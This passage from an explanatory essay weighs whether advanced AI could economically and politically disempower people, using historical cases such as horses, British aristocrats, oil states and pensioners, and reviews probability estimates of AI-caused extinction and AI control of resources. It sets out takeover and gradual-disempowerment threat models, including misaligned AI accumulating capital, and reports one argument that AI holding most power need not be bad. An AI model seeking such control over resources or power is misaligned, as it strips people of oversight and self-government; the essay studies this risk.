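The trap depends on several assumptions. Displaced workers have to earn less than before. If they found better-paid work, each firm's automation would bring its rivals extra customers, and firms would automate too little. Workers also have to spend much of their income on products of the firms that are automating, which is plausible for a whole economy but not for most single industries. Finally, nothing else can make up for the lost spending. Owners' spending could in principle replace it, but in the example they would have to spend 120% of what they save. Central banks and governments also try to support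 spending when it falls, which the basic model leaves out.

Whether owners lose also depends on the price of AI. If AI did the task for $10 rather than $40 and automating did not get harder, each firm would save $90, and all ten would be $18 better off after automating. The workers would lose as much as before. This limits the protection the trap might offer workers, because even if firms could cooperate, they would have no reason to hold back once AI was cheap enough.

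The model also measures only money, so it misses the benefit to people when lower prices let them buy more with it. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which prices adjust and everything produced is used. Automation can still lower people's consumption there, but for other reasons, such as gains going to owners outside the country's households. In the bad scenario, automation also makes old equipment obsolete and erodes workers' skills. When Bayraktar instead assumes that AI helps people move into skilled work, consumption rises substantially at the same level of automation. A rough comparison with current data places the United States near the boundary between the good scenario and the bad one. Bayraktar chose several of the key numbers to create the scenarios, so the results are better evidence about which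 factors matter than about which scenario will happen.

The layoff trap also describes a period of change. A later summary of the model, quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI*, describes "a transitioning economy" in which AI displaces people faster than they find new work. It is unclear whether that has begun. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a fall in young workers' employment, but with additional controls the fall is not notable until 2024. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, therefore considers it plausible that something other than AI caused the earlier drop in hiring.

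### Law, liability and customers

Competition favours profitable firms, and cheap labour is only one source of profit. A firm that replaces its workers with AI can fail while rivals that keep theirs survive, if customers leave, courts award damages against it or the law forbids the change.

The layoff-trap model treats human-made and AI-made products as identical, so customers in it can't prefer the human version. Santens, however, expects people with a secure income to pay extra for live music or handmade goods. In the bookkeeping example, a firm with human staff could survive if its customers would pay $60 more per job. Some people might pay that much more for a human therapist or singer. But few know who did the accounts of the company that made their shoes, and companies buying from other companies face the same pressure on costs.

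Liability protects workers only while AI's mistakes cost more than theirs. If an AI bookkeeper's errors cost its firm $70 more per job than a person's would, that outweighs the $60 saving. But once AI makes fewer mistakes, liability rules favour the firm that has replaced its staff, and a hospital might have to explain to a court why it still relied on a human.

Laws can protect people for longer, because they bind every competitor at once. If all pharmacies must employ a pharmacist, none can undercut the others by doing without one. Falk and Tsoukalas favour taxing each automated task by the amount that automating it costs rival firms. In the example, the tax is $64.80. It turns a firm's private gain of $52.80 into a loss of $12, which is also what each firm loses when all of them automate. Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income would not have this effect, because people would receive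 it whether or not they had been laid off. Santens replies that a basic income would let people retrain or hold out for a better job, and so recover more of their lost pay.

Firms could avoid a tax in one country by moving the automated work to another, unless the tax covered imports. The tax would also have to withstand the lobbying that Kulveit and colleagues expect from firms that gain by replacing people.

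## Social groups that lost economic importance

A law that makes pharmacies employ pharmacists lasts only while people with political influence want to keep it. People have much of that influence because others need their work, so laws protecting human jobs may be hardest to defend when workers need them most. Still, aristocrats, kings and pensioners have kept wealth or rights without doing work that anyone depended on. Other groups that lost their economic importance also lost their property and sometimes their lives.

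### What people have that horses lacked

Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect these differences to matter increasingly if human labour loses its value. Individuals own all the private wealth in capitalist countries, directly or through retirement funds, so in principle they could live on the income from machines instead of wages. They can also vote for a share of that income, and revolt if their government ignores them.

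People also decide for themselves how many children to have, whereas owners decided how many horses to breed, and the number of horses collapsed once breeding them was no longer profitable. Low wages could still lead people to have fewer children, but birth rates have fallen in many countries while wages rose, so the number of people depends much less on the value of their work than the number of horses did.

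Each of these protections has gaps. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a population has generally owned little more than 5% of its wealth. If all income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, that half would receive about 5%. If they now receive 20%, mostly as wages, the economy would have to quadruple before they were as well off as they are today.

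Votes can fill part of that gap. Alaskans voted two to one for a fund that saves some of the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884, about a sixth of the federal poverty guideline for a single person. But officials could cut the payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that residents could receive only what the legislature approved.

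The success of a revolt depends on how many people join it, but also on how soldiers respond. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917 after troops in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to suppress. Automated forces might not change sides in this way.

### Trade and rivalry between AI systems

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the fate of horses is a good guide to what superintelligent AI would do to humanity. He argues in a working paper that people could not rely on trade with such systems, or on rivalry between the systems, to survive.

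His argument is about opportunity cost, or what someone gives up by using a resource one way rather than another. People are fond of horses and still keep millions, but they were not fond enough to set aside huge areas of farmland for horse feed forever. AI systems with goals of their own would face the same choice about the land and energy that people need. They could leave people too little to live on without disliking them.

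Trade would not protect people for the same reason it did not protect horses, whose comparative advantage did not cover the cost of their upkeep. Farmers and haulage firms competed with each other throughout the horse's decline, but this only gave them more reason to stop feeding animals they did not need. Competition between AI systems would protect people only if at least one side gained something from having them.

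Lowenstein limits the argument to AI that does not specifically aim at human welfare. The argument also needs a further step to cover people who own land, because horses never owned the fields that grew their feed. If courts enforce people's title, an AI system has to buy or rent the land from them. So the argument applies to people who own nothing, and to everyone else only if they sell or if property rights fail.

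### The British landed aristocracy

Both optimists and pessimists cite the British aristocracy, whose members lived on rents and ran the country before industry created a larger source of wealth. In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, including 56% of England and 93% of Scotland, according to a review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* in The New York Review of Books. The English figure is uncertain, because the historian Lawrence Stone, reviewing the same book for the London Review of Books, wrote that the landed class owned about 75% of England and Wales.

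Britain's landed families also controlled Parliament. In 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons, or 60%, came from the nobility or gentry. Between the world wars, barely a tenth of members came from landed families. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes, and in 1911 it lost the power to block most laws outright. Most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999. Up to 92 stayed on until 2026, when, according to the House of Lords Library, a bill to remove them received royal assent on 18 March.

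Landowners still had a majority in the House of Commons about a century after cotton mills began to spread, so a class can keep political power for generations after others have found a bigger source of wealth. The growth of industry contributed only indirectly to the landowners' fall. The more direct causes were cheap American grain, which cut farm rents from the late 1870s, the extension of the vote to more men, and a Liberal government's decision to tax the rich.

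British hereditary peers kept their wealth better than their power. Matthew Bond and Julien Morton collected probate records, which value a person's estate at death, for 3,074 peers who died between 1858 and 2018. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that the average estate was worth over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. On average, peers stayed among the richest 1% of Britons throughout.

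Historians had usually dated the British aristocracy's economic decline from the farming depression of the 1870s. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) finds that it began only after the First World War, and that peers' wealth followed that of other rich people rather than the price of farmland. The richest 1% owned about 70% of British wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40% in 1920 and later reached 80%. An earlier article from the same project, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates serious decline from the Second World War, partly because newly ennobled businessmen had kept peers' average wealth up between the wars. It also finds that peers' estates have regained their Victorian value after inflation, but not relative to national wealth.

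The records probably make land look less important than it was. They leave out property held in family settlements, which included most of the great estates, so it is not very surprising that the totals don't follow land prices. They also leave out landowners without a title. Stone thinks most small squires were finished, financially and politically, by the 1920s. But the historian Mark Rothery examined 250 gentry families and found no significant fall in their wealth between 1870 and 1935.

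### The aristocracy as a warning and as a reassurance

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses the aristocracy to warn that people who own everything when AI takes over the economy could still miss out on the new wealth. In a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he says that aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could watch the entrepreneurs at work, yet mostly missed out. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

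He is right about the relative decline, but the evidence is against the rest. The probate records show no fall in peers' wealth before the First World War. The economic historian Peter Lindert found that titled families pulled further ahead of the middle class during the Industrial Revolution. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had moved money out of farmland by the late nineteenth century, but probate records give only totals, so they cannot confirm what the peers bought. When peers did become poorer, the cause was more likely war and taxation than a failure to invest in factories.

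*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) explains how owners lose their position. Industry created new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, which earned much more than land. Investors could not buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which paid for their own expansion and needed few outside investors. Landlords could charge tenants nearly all that a field was worth because they knew what it could produce. They did not know this about factories, so industrialists kept more of the gains. Managers also know much more about a company than its shareholders do, and owners can lose control of a firm long before they lose their shares.

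If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by only 1% in each round of investment, it halves after 69 rounds. Beren thinks established owners have probably captured less than half of new value in practice.

Suppose the original owners reinvest everything, and newcomers take half of the growth that the owners' capital produces. Each time the economy doubles, the owners become 50% richer, but their share of total wealth falls by a quarter. After ten doublings, the economy is 1,024 times its original size, and the owners are about 58 times as rich but hold less than 6% of total wealth.

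Whether that is a disaster depends on which outcome one fears. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks it could be harmless. Commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues the day it appeared in January 2025, he argued that the aristocracy lost influence, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He thought AI systems could likewise become more powerful than people while both benefit from trade. He also argued that AI systems may themselves deserve moral consideration, so a world in which they hold most of the power need not be bad.

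Beren also expects people to become richer, possibly far richer, while their share shrinks towards zero. So Barnett and Beren agree about much of the economics but disagree about whether it is safe or desirable for people to have so little power. The history of British peers can't settle that disagreement, because the peers had unusually close ties to the people who took power from them. Aristocrats married bankers' daughters, sat on company boards and sent their sons to school with the sons of industrialists. The new governing class relied on the same property law as the old one.

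British peers are also a favourable sample. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that we notice the royal families that survived and forget those that did not. The French, Russian and Chinese monarchies fell to revolutions. Russian nobles lost their estates after 1917, and so did large landowners in eastern Germany after 1945. The base rate of ruin is therefore very different if the reference class is landed elites in industrialising countries rather than British dukes.

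Constitutional monarchs are a similar case. Duvenaud asks how kings with absolute power became figureheads with little room to act. The British monarch still has palaces and an income, and laws still need royal assent, so formal authority can survive without much control. But the monarchy lost its power largely through open conflict. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, and Parliament had him executed in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave way knowing what had happened to those who resisted, so their history is closer to a takeover followed by a negotiated surrender than to a slow economic decline.

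### States that live on oil and minerals

Rentier states, which depend on revenue from oil or similar sources, are a more direct test of what governments do when they need little from their citizens. These countries tend to be badly or undemocratically governed, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse.

There is evidence that dependence on oil makes countries less democratic, but it is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They followed individual countries over time and did not find that growing reliance on oil or minerals made those countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered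 in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil harms democracy when the ruler gets the money, which suggests that AI's effect on democracy would also depend on who owns it.

Norway is the usual exception to the resource curse. It was an established democracy with a competent civil service before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it now saves the revenue in a fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Botswana has held regular elections since independence while depending largely on diamonds, and its voters removed the ruling party in 2024. These cases suggest that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. They are less reassuring about AI, because oil and gas make up only about a fifth of Norway's economy and the state still needs Norwegians to do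 nearly everything else.

Qatar only partly fits the theory. Its citizens have few political rights, as expected, but the state gives them free health care and well-paid public jobs even though it could produce gas without most of them. Foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, do most of the work and have far weaker claims on the state. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, oil made the ruling family rich and left much of the population poor. When a state lives on resource revenue, its citizens seem more likely to lack political power than to be poor.

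Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this history to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI produces most of the income of states and companies, neither will have much reason to invest in people's education and health. They use oil states to explain this incentive, not to calculate how likely the outcome is. They propose remedies that include strengthening democratic institutions before this happens and building AI tools that make ordinary people more productive.

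AI could remove more restraints on the state than oil does, because it could also replace the state's staff. But democracies can see AI coming and already have many of the institutions that protected Norway, which had only a few years to prepare for its oil.

### Whether democracy spread because states needed people

Duvenaud thinks states in the West have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that countries with educated, politically free citizens built stronger economies and armies. In his words, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Ben Garfinkel notes in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that democracy was rare for most of recorded history and spread only over the past two centuries, alongside industrialisation. If industrial conditions made democracy possible, he argues, automation might end it. *When the Robots Rise*, published in The National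 Interest, similarly argues that elites who need less labour and force from the masses would have less reason to put up with democracy.

Slavery is a counterexample to Duvenaud's remark. Caribbean sugar planters depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, yet often worked them to death and bought others. A ruler who needs people's work can either pay for it or force it, so being needed benefits people mainly when they can also refuse to work.

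The history of voting also gives the theory mixed support. Before the First World War, about 40% of British men had no vote. In 1918 Parliament gave it to nearly all of them, including soldiers, and to most women over 30. This change only partly fits the theory, because many of the women who had made shells and bullets were under 30 and had to wait until 1928.

Agustina Paglayan examined 109 countries across 200 years and found that governments typically set up mass primary education decades before they became democratic. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, when its king still ruled without a parliament. A state that needs educated workers and soldiers can therefore educate them without letting them vote. India, by contrast, let all adults vote in its first general election, in 1951–52, when only about 18% of its people could read.

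Studies of how Britain widened the vote also complicate the theory. Aidt and Franck, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, analysed the votes on the Great Reform Act of 1832 and found only limited support for modernisation theory, the idea that economic development leads to democracy. Another explanation is that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that this fear helped, but think many elites also expected to gain. They expected a larger electorate to make politicians spend less on favours for a few and more on public services such as clean water, which fast-growing cities badly needed.

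So economic need was neither necessary nor sufficient for democracy, though it could still have made democracy more likely. Fear of revolution is not a much safer basis for democracy, since it also depends on something AI could weaken. Duvenaud expects states to treat people without jobs as a threat, because they would have the time, and the AI assistants, to protest far more effectively than people can today. A state that no longer needed their work could respond by restricting their freedom. He adds that if everyone lived on payments from a fixed fund, each group would also have a reason to silence the others, because any money the others won would come out of its own share.

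Lizzeri and Persico's explanation is the most hopeful of these because it can hold even when elites don't need anyone's labour or fear anyone's violence, though they must want the same public services as everyone else.

### Colonised peoples

The worst outcomes in this history happened to colonised peoples, but they are not simple examples of economic displacement. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that some 90% of them had died by 1600. The estimate is uncertain, like all figures for the population before contact. The main cause was European diseases, made worse by war, famine and forced labour, rather than competition from more productive workers.

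The colonisers also often needed the people they were harming, but this did not protect them, just as it did not protect enslaved people in the Caribbean. Spain forced Andean villagers to work in the silver mines of Potosí, where many died.

The nineteenth-century United States is a closer parallel for AI, because many settlers wanted Native Americans' land much more than their labour. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own language. In 1832 they won a Supreme Court case against Georgia, which had tried to impose its laws on their territory. The federal government still used soldiers to force about 16,000 Cherokee west in 1838–39, and around 4,000 died.

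Native Americans lost land to soldiers at first, and later lost much more through the law. Under an 1887 act, the federal government divided tribal land into individual plots and sold much of the remainder to settlers. Native American landholdings fell by almost two-thirds, from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Many families lost their plots through sales, unpaid taxes or fraud, even though the legal system recognised private property.

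The history of the Iroquois Confederacy also gives some support to Lowenstein's doubts about rivalry. In the early eighteenth century the Confederacy kept much of its independence by playing France and Britain off against each other. Each wanted it as an ally, or at least as a neutral, because it could affect which of them won. The Confederacy lost that advantage when Britain won Canada in 1763.

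These cases involved conquest, so they are poor evidence about how a peaceful change would go. They are better evidence about formal property rights, which protected people badly when their neighbours wanted what they owned, did not regard them as equals, and controlled the courts and the army.

### Pensioners

Barnett prefers to compare humanity to retired people. They live on savings, investments and government payments, and few of them worry that stronger, younger people will take everything they own. He argues that the law could also protect people from AI, just as it already protects every individual from the much greater combined power of everyone else.

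Pensioners are a useful case because they have remained secure for generations without being needed at work. Rich countries spend an average of about 8% of their output on public pensions. But economic crises have weakened this security. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, and Russian inflation of around 2,500% in 1992 wiped out the savings of millions of older people. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to the Social Security benefits they have paid towards, so Congress can change them.

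Society rarely abandons its pensioners, because older people vote in large numbers. They also have children who would otherwise have to support them, and every young worker expects to be old one day. A generation that abandoned its parents would set an example for its own children. AI systems will never become old humans, so they would lack that reason for restraint unless their designers or the law supplied another. Pensioners also depend on human police officers and judges, who have parents of their own.

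Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, doubted that laws could bind superintelligent AI at all. He asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. They could not have, but unlike those animals, people are writing the first laws for AI and training the systems that will have to follow them. How much this helps depends on whether the training works.

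### Whether shares and taxes would protect people

Many economists would expect shares in the companies that profit from AI, and taxes on those companies, to protect people who can no longer earn wages. The economist Patrick Francois thinks societies will do well if those who own the key inputs share the income with those who own only their labour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, finds their case for economic disempowerment unconvincing as it stands.

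Jan Kulveit, the first author of the original paper, answered that property rights seem very stable to people in the United States or Britain, but exist only because the state enforces them. Taxes also depend on the state, so if people live on shares and benefits, their safety depends on it much more. He also doubts that people would keep control of income collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and kings once decided how to spend what its predecessors collected, but the king now has almost no say.

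His critic replied that living on dividends instead of wages changes nothing, because property already depends entirely on the state. The critic is right about property, but people who can work do not depend entirely on what they own. A worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. Wages act as insurance against failures of the state, and people who could no longer sell their labour would lose it.

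The two sides also disagreed about investment. The critic expects AI advisers to invest for people, as venture capitalists do for their clients today, and thinks this would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned, meaning that it did not pursue its users' interests. Kulveit's side pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in the leading private AI companies, however good their advice. Another participant noted that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Most people would therefore lose ground to the few humans who are allowed to invest, rather than to AI.

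The comparison with the aristocracy depends heavily on whether AI is aligned. A commenter on Beren's essay observes that if owners had AI that was both competitive and loyal, they would be like aristocrats who held a given share of Britain's capital and also had the same share of its industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Managers would have no important knowledge that owners lacked, and newcomers would capture little of the value. Without loyal AI, Turner's other objection becomes serious. If AI systems earn a higher return on their capital than people do and reinvest it, they eventually own nearly everything.

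People might still live very well for a long time. Duvenaud expects AI to make most goods and services cheaper at first, and thinks people could enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. The danger would come later, when land or energy became scarce again. A family living on an acre would be using resources that could run millions of digital minds, and the government might come to see this as selfish. Duvenaud calls this one of the less certain parts of the argument, and accepts that people might keep collecting a small rent forever.

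## Probabilities calculated from reference classes

Horses, hand-weavers and aristocrats show how a group can lose its economic role or its power, but these cases don't provide a probability for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to calculate some probabilities from historical frequencies. He looked for past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, and counted how often those events had ended badly.

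His calculation leaves out horses, vanished occupations and displaced social classes. He did consider two related cases, the projected loss of minority languages and the decline of self-employment. Self-employment was nearly universal before the Industrial Revolution and now covers about 10% of working Americans. He excluded both cases because they mostly reflected people joining a larger group, which is not much like extinction. We can't use his percentages to judge what horses, occupations or classes imply about AI, and nobody seems to have published a later calculation that includes them.

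### Two outcomes and six reference classes

Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction and the share of the resources otherwise available to people that AI would control. Extinction falls under loss of population, but control of resources is harder to match with any of the four outcomes because AI could run most of the economy while following people's instructions. He notes that this might even be good for them. He expects the risk of permanent disempowerment to lie between his two sets of figures.

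His priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% and 4%. For control of resources, they range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%.

Each outcome has two means because he averages the estimates in two ways. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. His geometric mean multiplies the odds together and takes a root, which gives very small estimates much more influence. For 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 1%. The 0.03% and 4% figures use the same evidence, so the more than hundredfold gap between them comes from the averaging method.

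These are his figures for fifty years, with the arithmetic mean before the geometric one:

| Reference class | Extinction: range | Extinction: means | AI control: range | AI control: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | 0–67% | 6.7%, 0.5% | nearly 0–50% | 6.0%, 0.01% |
| Known extinction threats | 0–0.06% | 0.005%, 0.0004% | – | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 4.7–50% | 20%, 29% |
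| Earlier inventions | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9%, 2.8% | 1.3–18% | 14%, 9% |
| Existing AI | 0–0.10% | 0.07%, 0.14% | 34–69% | 31%, 56% |
| Product defects | nearly 0–59% | 2.3%, 0.06% | – | – |
| All classes | | 3.8%, 0.03% | | 16%, 26% |

The combined figures depend heavily on the weights. Within a class, he starts with equal weights, reduces them where two estimates measure nearly the same thing, and occasionally favours one he finds more convincing. Across classes, he gives the most weight to species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. With only his top two classes, the arithmetic mean would be 5.0% if species got three-quarters of the weight and 1.7% if known threats did.

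The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The highest figure, 0.056% over fifty years, is for bioterrorism and comes from extrapolating a curve of attack death tolls to 8 billion. He thinks these figures are probably too low as a guide to AI, because an AI system with hostile goals might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. But they could also be too high, because researchers have studied these threats well enough to estimate them from data, which nobody has managed for AI.

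The calculation includes governments and corporations because they combine many people's thinking, and so are arguably more intelligent than any individual. American government spending equals 44% of national output, for example, and corporations own more than half of the world's assets. He halves such figures to allow for the possibility that AI would take a long time to gain control. One of his measures is that 99.9% of people are citizens of some state, but a state does not control everything its citizens own. He acknowledges the bigger difficulty, that these organisations consist of people.

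He finds the last two classes least informative. For existing AI, he fitted curves to deaths in a database of AI incidents, but none passed a test of fit. For product defects, he used measures as different as the share of car models that makers recall within 50 years (58.5%) and the chance of dying from recalled meat (about 1 in 5 billion). Product defects have little in common with human extinction, so it is reasonable that these figures count for little in his total.

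### What happened to other species when humans arrived

About half of all megafauna (large animal) species died out after humans reached their part of the world. If AI affected people as people affected megafauna, the estimate would be 50%. Freitas-Groff also calculates an average across intelligent species. There are eight species of great ape, including humans, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average is 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%. Averaging over all primates, of which there are about 450 species, gives 50% ÷ 450, or 0.11%.

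He does the same with other measures of what humans did:

| Animals that died out | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera (groups of related species) | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

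For genera, he divides by the four genera of great apes and the 72 genera of primates.

Dividing is necessary because a base rate has to include the cases in which nothing happened. We notice humans because they caused so many extinctions, and counting them alone would be like estimating the risk of fire from a list of houses that burned down. Chimpanzees and orangutans also use tools and have large frontal lobes, so they plausibly belong in a class of intelligent animals.

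The argument against dividing is that the other cases may not belong in the reference class. The worry about AI concerns something far more intelligent than everything around it, and only humans have been in that position. If so, the class contains one case, and it went very badly for other species. He accepts that humans, the one exception among the primates, are probably also the most intelligent of them, and that superhuman AI could therefore be more dangerous to people than people were to megafauna.

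Dividing also makes the answer depend on how zoologists classify apes. They recognised the eighth great ape, the Tapanuli orangutan, only in 2017. A year earlier the calculation would have given 7.1% instead of 6.25%, although nothing about prehistoric extinctions had changed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, makes a well-known version of the comparison. Bostrom writes that other animals are stronger than humans, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, calls this kind of argument suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

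Carlsmith's example shows that a lead in intelligence is not enough, which supports counting the other apes. But it doesn't show that AI would resemble a chimpanzee rather than a human. Gorillas are better evidence about loss of control than about extinction, since they are endangered but still alive.

### How humans drove animals to extinction

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt looks at why extinctions happen as well as how often. Most predators do not eliminate their prey. Prey evolve better defences, and if they become scarce anyway, the predators starve and the prey recover. Humans, however, could hunt one animal to extinction because they had other animals and plants to eat. They also cooperated well and used tools, and the dogs, pigs and rats they brought with them killed island species that had never faced such predators.

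Steinhardt concludes that a new species is most dangerous to an existing one when the existing species has not had time to adapt, and when the new species does not depend on it to reproduce. AI already changes much faster than people evolve. But it still depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations, so for now it lacks the independence that helped make humans so destructive. If AI and robots became a general substitute for human labour, they would gain that independence.

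Freitas-Groff reports that 62–80% of megafauna disappeared in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. He compares these sudden arrivals to a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The parallel is loose, because people can change their laws within a few years in response to a new danger, while mammoths could adapt only over many generations. Still, it suggests that the speed of AI's arrival matters as well as its eventual ability.

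In the review that Steinhardt follows, humans were the main cause of these extinctions in Australia and North America, but climate change caused most of those in Eurasia. Attributing the whole 50% to humans therefore overstates their effect, though it is hard to say by how much.

The animals also suffered mostly from hunting and habitat loss, whereas the arguments about AI are usually about competition. Ecologists have a theory, competitive exclusion, that two species living in the same way cannot coexist for long, but Freitas-Groff finds little empirical support for it. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, would be a closer match because they lived much as our ancestors did. But climate change may have killed many of them, and some interbred with our ancestors, so the base rate is unclear.

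### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple base rate would be zero. It would be zero even if there had been only a few inventions, too few to justify that estimate. Freitas-Groff avoids this problem by starting from a prior and adjusting it for the number of inventions that people have survived.

Suppose every threatening invention has the same unknown chance, *p*, of causing extinction. Before looking at history, he gives *p* a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which statisticians also call the Jeffreys prior. It makes values of *p* near 0 or 1 more likely than values in the middle, and its mean is 50%. Its density is proportional to

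$$p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$$

If *p* is the chance of extinction each time, the chance of surviving *n* inventions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Multiplying the prior by this gives

$$p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{n-1/2}$$

which is a Beta(0.5, *n* + 0.5) distribution. The mean of a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the estimated chance of extinction from the next invention is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + (n + 0.5)} = \frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

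With nine past cases, this is 0.5/10, or 5%. With 81, it is 0.5/82, or 0.61%. These match two of his published estimates. He gets the higher one by counting broad categories of threatening invention, and the lower one by counting each invention separately.

The forecasters' rule of thumb, 1/(*n* + 2), uses a different prior and gives 9.1% and 1.2% for the same numbers, almost twice the other rule's results. Both rules give an uninformative 50% when *n* is zero.

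He also calculates how high the risk could have been without making humanity's survival very surprising. If each of nine categories had carried a 40% risk, people would have had only a 1% chance of surviving all nine. For 81 inventions, a 1% chance of survival corresponds to a risk of 5.5% each. These are upper limits, and he thinks even the 5% and 0.61% are probably too high as priors, because they leave out other evidence about how hard it is to kill all humans.

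Choosing *n* is the weakest part of the calculation, because it requires deciding which inventions would have looked threatening at the time and whether to count them in groups. Survivorship is also a problem, because only survivors can do the counting, and they would find no extinctions in their past whether the risk had been high or low.

He uses the same method for control of resources, but here some past inventions did transform the world. If *k* of *n* inventions did so, the estimated probability for AI is (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), and his results range from 1.3% to 18%. He then treats this probability as a share of resources, though he recognises that a 14% chance of AI transforming the world is different from AI controlling 14% of the world's resources.

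In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used a related method to estimate when AGI would arrive. He treated years of research, researchers' time and computing power as attempts that might have produced AGI but hadn't. His central estimate was about an 8% chance by the end of 2036, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%. He said the range was wide because choosing reference classes and relating them to AGI was highly subjective.

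A single percentage does not show how much evidence is behind it. A 50% chance of heads estimated from thousands of coin tosses looks the same as the 50% that these rules give when there are no past cases. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a risk occurring. For extinction from AI, the evidence could be weak on both sides.

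### Mistakes in the summary figures

Two of Freitas-Groff's fifty-year averages, both in the class of existing AI, fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged, which is impossible for a correct average.

For AI's share of the economy, the arithmetic mean is 30.5%, below the stated minimum of 34.3%. The seven estimates he lists run from 52% to 69%, so their mean should be over 50%. He may have halved the mean, as he did for governments and corporations, without adjusting the range. In the ten-year version, the maximum (36.1%) is lower than the minimum (58.8%).

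For the chance that AI kills 8 billion people, the table gives a geometric mean of 0.139%, which is higher than its maximum of 0.104%. The maximum is probably wrong. The highest annual estimate, 0.0104%, comes to about 0.52% over fifty years, but the table repeats the ten-year figure.

Neither mistake changes the extinction results much. A third problem affects one of his headline numbers, the 26% geometric mean for AI's control of resources within fifty years. The corresponding figure is 0.8% for ten years and 3.3% for all time, so AI would apparently control far more within fifty years than over all time. No reference class has a higher geometric mean for fifty years than for all time, so if the weights are the same, their combination should not have one either.

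Combining his four class means with equal weights gives about 5%. Giving more weight to species, as he says he does, lowers it further. The range of means for control of resources should therefore probably be from a few per cent to 16%, rather than from 16% to 26%. His most interesting conclusion, that AI is much more likely to control a large part of the world's resources than to cause extinction, still holds. The arithmetic means are 16% for control and 4% for extinction, and even a geometric mean of 2% or 3% for control would be far above the 0.03% for extinction.

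He thinks risks in the single digits or low double digits, in percent, fit the historical classes well. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction above 50% has to rely on a very particular choice of cases, such as humans and megafauna, or on arguments specific to AI.

### Wars, famines and epidemics

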